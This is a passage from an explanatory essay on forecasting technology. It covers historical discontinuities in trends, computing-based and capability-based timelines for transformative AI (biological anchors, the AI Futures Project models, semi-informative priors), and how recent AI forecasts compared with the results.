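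Fisher and Severini point out that Kurzweil extends his law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. Nobody has a consistent measure of progress over such a period, so the shape of the curve depends on which milestones he counts. The evidence from computing is much better, but it covers only one family of technologies, and companies in that field used Moore's law as a plan and spent heavily to keep up with it.

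### How often progress jumps

Trend extrapolation can also fail because of a discontinuity, a jump in a measured quantity far above what its past trend implied. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the largest search for such jumps. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and collected data on 38 related trends. Because they chose the trends this way rather than at random, their results are closer to an upper limit on how common jumps are than to an estimate.

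*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) measures jumps in 38 trends by how many years of progress each represents at the previous rate. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, reaching 800 five years later is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Jumps of ten years or more occurred in 20 of the trends. But many of the trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, and only ten events, each described in the paper, caused a clear jump of more than a century.

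| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a huge scale |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Mainly its size |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Cable instead of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | A cable that lasted |
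| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A more powerful gun |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Airplanes instead of ships |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | A thinner design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets instead of airplanes |
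| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

Grace does not settle how often a new kind of technology is responsible. By a rough count, one was responsible in six of these ten cases: the two telegraph cables, the flight, nuclear weapons, the missile and the superconductor. The *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the bridge were mainly extreme versions of things people already built, and the pyramid could be counted either way.

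Some of the jumps came from thresholds. Airplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. The missile is an even clearer case, because an unpowered projectile has to be moving extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace thinks someone could have predicted that jump from the trend in rockets, but not from the record of Atlantic crossing speeds alone, which until then covered only ships and airplanes.

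The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and how they extend the past trend. Nuclear weapons were a vast improvement in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in cost. The first telegraph cable was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. The *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend in ship size shrinks from 400 years to between 11 and 13 if ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, as those of British warships were. Jumps were also more common in features that aren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends.

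On average, each trend had about one clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress per thousand years. A forecaster who extends a trend for 20 years would therefore have about a 2 percent risk of encountering such a jump. The risk is probably lower for a typical trend, since the researchers looked for trends with jumps. Sudden changes in the rate of progress are a more common danger, occurring at least once in 15 of the 38 trends.

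Jet engines and optical fiber surprised experts but hardly disturbed the relevant trends. Between 1903 and 1976, the airspeed record only once jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, in 1956, long after the first jets. AI Impacts found no such jump in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured by how much information a line could carry multiplied by how far. Someone who extended that trend in 1960 could have roughly predicted the performance of lines in 1990 without knowing about optical fiber.

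### What a given level will make possible

Such a forecaster would have known how much information a line could carry, but not what people would send over it. Wise found that Americans had predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Predicting the consequences of a trend requires a separate forecast, whose accuracy can't be judged from the accuracy of the trend.

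Over more than 30 years, computing power and the quality of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but computers' Elo ratings at chess rose by about the same number of points each year, according to a post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time. Computing power has improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without making people anything like ten billion times better off. Kurzweil himself calls sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level machine intelligence, which is one reason a hardware trend cannot be used on its own to predict when such intelligence will arrive.

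To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to know what level is enough. If a quantity doubles every D years and the forecaster knows the required level only to within a factor of F, the possible dates cover

D × log₂(F) years.

If a technology's performance doubles every two years and the threshold it must reach is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date is uncertain by about 20 years, even if the trend is perfectly regular. People can sometimes calculate the threshold, as Kao and Hockham did for optical fiber by using physics to work out how clear the glass had to be.

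Thresholds that depend on what customers want are harder to find. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT predicted that computer utilities, which would sell computing over a network as power companies sell electricity, would be common by the 1980s. Communications of the ACM's *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future* notes that they were right about the idea, now called the cloud, but 30 years too early. One likely reason for the delay is that computers became so cheap that people bought their own.

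## How forecasts of transformative AI arrive at a date

Forecasters of transformative AI face the same problem of finding the right threshold. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010 and predicted human-level AI for the same date. A supercomputer reached it in 2008, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not arrive then.

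Later forecasters have looked for a better threshold or tried to forecast without one. Their dates are not directly comparable because they forecast different events. Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI, and Tom Davidson forecast AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, concentrates on when AI will take over AI research.

### Computing thresholds

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when an AI project could afford it. The enabling technology in her forecast is cheap computing, and the research organization Epoch AI says her method treats computing as a key bottleneck.

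Moravec had counted only the computing needed to run a program as powerful as a brain. Training one takes far more. In Cotra's main approach, the number of operations is

F × H × KP^α,

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters, or adjustable weights. H is the horizon, meaning how many seconds of experience the model needs to find out whether something it tried worked. The last part, KP^α, is the number of such trials the model needs, which grows with its size.

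Cotra's central estimate for F was 10^16, ten times her estimate for a brain, and her central estimate for P was about 3 × 10^14. Suppose that a model of this size needs 10^15 trials, or about three per parameter. Training then takes 10^31 operations if each trial lasts a second, and about 3 × 10^38 if each lasts a year. Cotra thought every trial length from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

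She therefore gave weight to several "anchors", each of which takes a different fact about biology as a guide to the computing required.

| Anchor | Computing needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 10^27 operations, 1,000 times what a brain performs by age 32 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds or minutes | About 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Enough for a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
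| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | Between the figures for short and long horizons | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months or years | About 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | About 10^41, the total for all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

The weights are judgments, and Cotra says she could understand someone putting 25 percent on the last row. She also reduced the probability of very low requirements, reasoning that if a few million dollars' worth of computing were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

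To get a date, Cotra projected how much AI projects would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

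An uncertain threshold produces a wider range of dates when effective computing, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows more slowly. Suppose the threshold is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. The possible dates cover 3/0.5 = 6 years if effective computing grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, and 30 years if it grows by a tenth of an order of magnitude (about 26 percent) a year.

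Growth may also slow partway, since companies can't multiply their spending forever. Suppose effective computing grows by half an order of magnitude a year for ten years and by a tenth of an order a year after that. A threshold four orders away then takes 8 years to reach, while one seven orders away takes 30. This is one reason such forecasts often have a long tail of late dates.

Cotra's date was late mainly because she underestimated how fast effective computing would grow, not because of her strange-looking anchors. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the result barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Cotra's figures implied that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, growing by 12 orders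 of magnitude takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it takes about 12.

Most of the gap came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200 percent. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not yet measure their progress toward it directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

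In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. The following year, Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates.

Cotra expected obstacles and breakthroughs she had not listed to distort her results. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI for the mid-2020s, because data, testing or regulation might still be missing when the computing became affordable, and understated it for the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, quotes her on this in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

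### Capability trends

By 2025 forecasters could measure what AI systems did instead of comparing them with brains. The research organization METR estimates the time horizons of AI systems on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) turns the trend in these horizons into dates in four steps.

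- Extend the time horizon as effective computing grows, until it reaches the level that the forecaster thinks an "automated coder" needs. This is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- Speed up progress along the way, because AI that writes code helps researchers to improve AI. The model limits this effect because researchers still need computing for their experiments.
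- Estimate how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it can do all the work of AI research.
- Project how fast AI research then accelerates, and whether it leads to superintelligence.

Like Sandberg's model of brain emulation, this is a Monte Carlo model, but the forecasters adjust the results by hand. Eli Lifland, for example, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. His 80 percent range ran from 2027 to 2085.

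The required time horizon is largely a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80 percent success rate would be enough for an automated coder, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Those figures differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice between them moves the date by 3.4 years.

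The shape of the trend matters as much. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to eventually take less time than the last. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a date of about 2029 for an automated coder with this assumption, and 2034 with a constant doubling time and everything else unchanged.

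The same AI can also have very different time horizons depending on the test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, at a 50 percent success rate, AI would have a horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90 percent success rate, the predicted horizon was more like hours or days.

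In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one and its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a simple exponential trend, shortening the required horizon would by itself bring the date forward by six to nine months, without any change in what AI could do.

### Replacing the time horizon

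In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the threshold, partly because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the uplift is now U, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of A, and U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

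D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the threshold at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

The current uplift is now the larger problem. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for it was 1.04, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

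A high uplift also may not show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95 percent of the coding instantly and programmers had to do the other 5 percent, coding would go 20 times faster. That meets Kokotajlo's threshold, but the company would still need programmers. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so programmers wouldn't always have to do the remaining part.

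All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and each threshold goes into the same model of computing and research. The forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model predicted before he set his uplift figures.

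Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research prompted the latest revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded by forecasting that, unless people deliberately slowed development, 2027 would probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

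### What happens when the model leaves something out

The group's earlier model, which accompanied the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave an earlier date partly because it left out some prerequisites. With median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model moved that date to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on AI research, partly because the old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. Another year came from including the computing that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had also omitted. The rest came from slower expected growth in computing and staff, and from other revised inputs.

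In this method, the enabling technology is AI that can do AI research. An unlisted breakthrough before that point would bring the date forward. The forecast already partly includes later breakthroughs, because Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to make them. An unlisted obstacle could delay everything that follows. Brendan Halstead suggests that AI might gain technical skill faster than it becomes trustworthy, in which case coding uplift would grow more slowly.

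The time from automated research to superintelligence is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.2 years when each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 26 years when each takes 1.2 times as long. The *AI 2027* model used a ratio of about 0.7. The December 2025 model had a median ratio of 1.2, but that counts only improvements in research taste, and growth in computing would make the actual process faster.

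### Priors that name no technology

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the probability of AGI without relying on a trend or a threshold. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and hears each year only how much effort researchers have put in and whether they have built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving in the next year. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

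The simplest version of Davidson's method needs a starting year and p, the chance of success in the first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(n + 1/p).

This chance falls as failures accumulate, because they suggest that the problem is harder than it first seemed. With the exponential waiting times used earlier, the chance stays the same however many attempts have failed.

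Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating chances from past trials, is the special case in which p is 1/2. It would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving in the first ten years of research. Davidson instead based p on how often people succeed at comparable things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

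With p at 1/300 and 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, or 0.27 percent. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years is

(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379,

so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2 percent. It is 1.5 percent if p is 1/1,000 and 8.9 percent if p is 1/100.

Davidson also measured effort in other ways. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the central figure to 8 percent, and counting computing raises it to 15 percent, because both have been growing quickly. After combining these versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

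The method ignores all evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026, repeating the calculation with 70 failures gives a chance of 1 − 369/379, or 2.6 percent, that it will arrive by 2036. Most of the decline comes from having fewer years left, but the chance for the next year has also fallen, from 1/364 to 1/370. AI's progress in programming and mathematics during the six years between the two calculations makes no difference to the result.

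Davidson acknowledged this limitation. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. The same omission now makes those probabilities too low.

The method doesn't require forecasters to list the enabling technologies, so they can't leave one out. Every year without AGI counts as a failure, whether researchers made a lesser breakthrough or discovered a new obstacle. This makes the method most useful when a field has no measurable progress to extrapolate. It can also expose overconfidence, since anyone who gives a much higher probability should be able to name the evidence for it.

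### Will the route be different from the anchor?

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky objected to any date for AGI based on the computing power of brains or evolution. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing, but the date also depends on how fast people learn to build AI and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky thought nobody could graph either of these.

He compared computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, he argued, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount AGI needs. If AGI arrived in 2040, he expected researchers to reach it "via some route that you don't know how to take". If it arrived in 2025, the route might be familiar, but Cotra's date would be wrong.

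Karnofsky replied that Cotra's estimate does not depend on researchers using the route she described. By the time they can afford an expensive method that works, somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one. A capability arrives by whichever route is ready first, so her median is closer to a soft upper limit on the date, and an unknown route is a reason to expect AGI earlier. Karnofsky had made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes, where he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method.

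The upper limit holds only if the expensive method would work, and Yudkowsky doubted it would. He mostly suspected that the design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up to the size Cotra's calculations required, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender for producing transformative AI. Neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and he suspected earlier researchers had changed methods more often because they were making less progress.

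Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about what to learn from past forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always put human-level AI 30 years in the future, and pointed out that Cotra's median fitted it exactly. Karnofsky answered that people who used her report had reached medians from under 15 years to 40, so the method did not lead to one particular date. He also thought that Moravec's forecast, with an error margin that put human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, was impressive for 1988, when most people would have ignored the possibility.

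Cotra and Karnofsky have been right so far about the route to transformative AI. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, and are far more capable than GPT-3. Companies have changed how they train and use them, most notably by having models reason at length before they answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change is too small to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. That seems fair for the underlying technology, although how much a method has to change before it becomes a new route is partly a matter of definition.

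Yudkowsky was also right that nobody could graph how much computing a given ability requires, which mattered more for the date. That amount fell much faster than Cotra expected, because researchers learned to use computing better. He expected AGI before 2050 even if neural networks were not the answer, because people would then look for something better. Most current forecasts also put AGI before 2050, though for a reason closer to Cotra's.

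Large neural networks are the dominant route to transformative AI. A route that the forecast omits can bring the date forward only if it overtakes them, which becomes less likely as the forecast date gets closer. Omitting a prerequisite on the main route could hide a long delay, because no other route is close behind.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that current systems may need to keep learning from experience after training, as people do, and to learn from much less data. He thought AI might automate most AI research without either ability, because companies could retrain their models often and let them learn from the work of every copy. If he is wrong, a forecast based on coding uplift could still look accurate for some time, because AI could keep taking over more of the programming before reaching the part it cannot do.

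## How recent AI forecasts have fared and what they are good for

Nobody can score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive until it arrives or the predicted date passes. But many of the people who publish these forecasts have also made predictions a year or two ahead about benchmark scores, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. Enough of those predictions have now resolved to show what kinds of errors forecasters make.

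### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would progress by the end of the year. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median answers with what happened.

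| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
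| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The main exception was Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on it.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The survey's starting figure for annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times the figure respondents saw. Respondents expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure, but it reached 4.75 times the correct one, a growth multiple 1.4 times as large as they expected. Multiplying the two errors, 1.36 and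 1.4, gives 1.9, so about half of the miss came from old data and half from underestimating growth.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

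AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group had the better date, although the project notes that the results would "naively" suggest that people who predicted the benchmarks well are also likely to be right about 2030. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they differ on how much a high score matters.

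### The pace of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* went much further and described, with numbers, how AI might automate AI research during 2027. Todd points out that the scenario followed the single course of events its forecasters thought most likely, and that its dates were earlier than their median forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

In early 2026 the forecasters graded themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, reality takes 20 months to cover what the scenario covers in 13. The average conceals a wide spread:

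- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, compared with a forecast of 85 percent.
- Time horizons on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, because that graph contained an error.
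- AI was speeding up AI research much less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo summarized it as 75 percent. They had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor one for SWE-bench, which may explain part of the increase.

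Three months later, the measure that had lagged the most appeared to be ahead. If AI caused about 80 percent of the doubling in pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, measured on a logarithmic scale, it multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own models had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4 percent.

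That is a serious miss if METR's estimate is right, but the estimate is very uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 if its share was still 80 percent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

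### Mostly too slow

Todd looked at AI forecasts over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the worst, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

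His own forecasts were more aggressive than most people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year before that. His other three formal forecasts were still within his stated ranges, though the one for company revenue may turn out too high.

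Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

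Todd was grading himself and chose which forecasts to discuss. Other forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was, and examples are easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2 percent. Another forecaster expected a small model that learned continuously to match GPT-4 within six months, which also did not happen. Todd's comparison is still informative because it includes the typical answers of large groups, which are harder to cherry-pick than individual remarks.

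### Ranges that were too narrow

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of them, readers gave a range that they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) could tell that the ranges were too narrow before the answers were known. On a question about the share of human participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them.

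If errors follow a bell curve, a range that should contain the answer 90 percent of the time must be about 2.4 times as wide as one that contains it 50 percent of the time. On this question, Carlini's readers would have needed to widen their ranges by at least that factor on average. Some had also missed recent news. A few gave ranges whose upper limits were below the level of the median human contestant, although Carlini thought AI was probably already better than that when he asked.

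Carlini found this overconfidence both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. His readers were also almost certain that the transformer would still be the dominant design in 2027, but very confident that something else would have replaced it by 2030.

### Dates for human-level AI

Published dates for human-level AI are spread over about a century, partly because the events differ.

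| Forecasters | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
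| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined below, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than stop using AI for coding | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | The same | November 2027 |

The median date by which surveyed researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues ran the later survey in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also surveyed researchers at more conferences, but found that this made no notable difference. A date that can move 13 years in one year should not be treated as accurate to within a few years. The same respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027, so they had not ruled out an early arrival despite their late median date.

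The expert panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

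LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. These dates are conditional, as Sandberg's emulation dates were. Multiplying the chances by 80 percent gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s.

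The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI would rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium and an 11 percent chance that it would matter even more. Together, these make 35 percent, well above the roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on averages and the second on medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

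Forecasters who use the same definition and model can also differ widely. In August, Lifland and colleagues each gave a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the date when AI would matter more to a company than its programmers. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The ranges start within five months of each other, and the forecasters disagree mostly about how long a delay could last if something goes wrong.

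### What caused the misses

In most of the misses since 2025, forecasters seem to have seen the relevant trend but misjudged how fast it would continue. Only a minority seem to have resulted from unexpected spillovers, which caused forecasts of telephone lines to fail in 1960.

Time horizons are the clearest case. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When a trend speeds up like this, a forecaster has to decide whether the change will last. Todd says he often chose a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that AI stayed on the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, although at the low end of a benchmark, going from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent.

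Cotra made the same kind of choice in January 2026. The best model then succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had been measured at about 12 hours. One more doubling in the next ten months would reach her forecast, so she already considered it much too conservative. The measurement was imprecise, however, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

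The LEAP experts seem to have expected the trend to slow. When their survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which would bring the horizon to 8 hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for 8 hours was 2030. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

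New AI methods, chiefly training models to reason at length, explain part of the acceleration. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to 24 percent while AI Digest's survey was still open. The jump was a surprise but not a spillover, because AI researchers had developed the method for AI. Once the result was public, respondents predicted the rest of the year's progress on that benchmark almost exactly.

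Ordinary research can also produce a jump if several improvements become ready together. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) explains a sudden improvement in OpenAI's models during 2026 this way. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. When it fixed the problem, it could use two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused computing power at once. gw does not claim to know this, but thinks anyone proposing a more dramatic cause should rule it out first. If gw is right, this problem was the bottleneck, and a forecaster outside the company would have had trouble seeing how close it was to being fixed.

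Companies built coding agents partly to help with AI research, so AI's contribution to that research is not a spillover either. The AI Futures Project predicted this contribution but was wrong about when it would become strong. Revenue is a more ordinary case, since it grew faster than a known trend.

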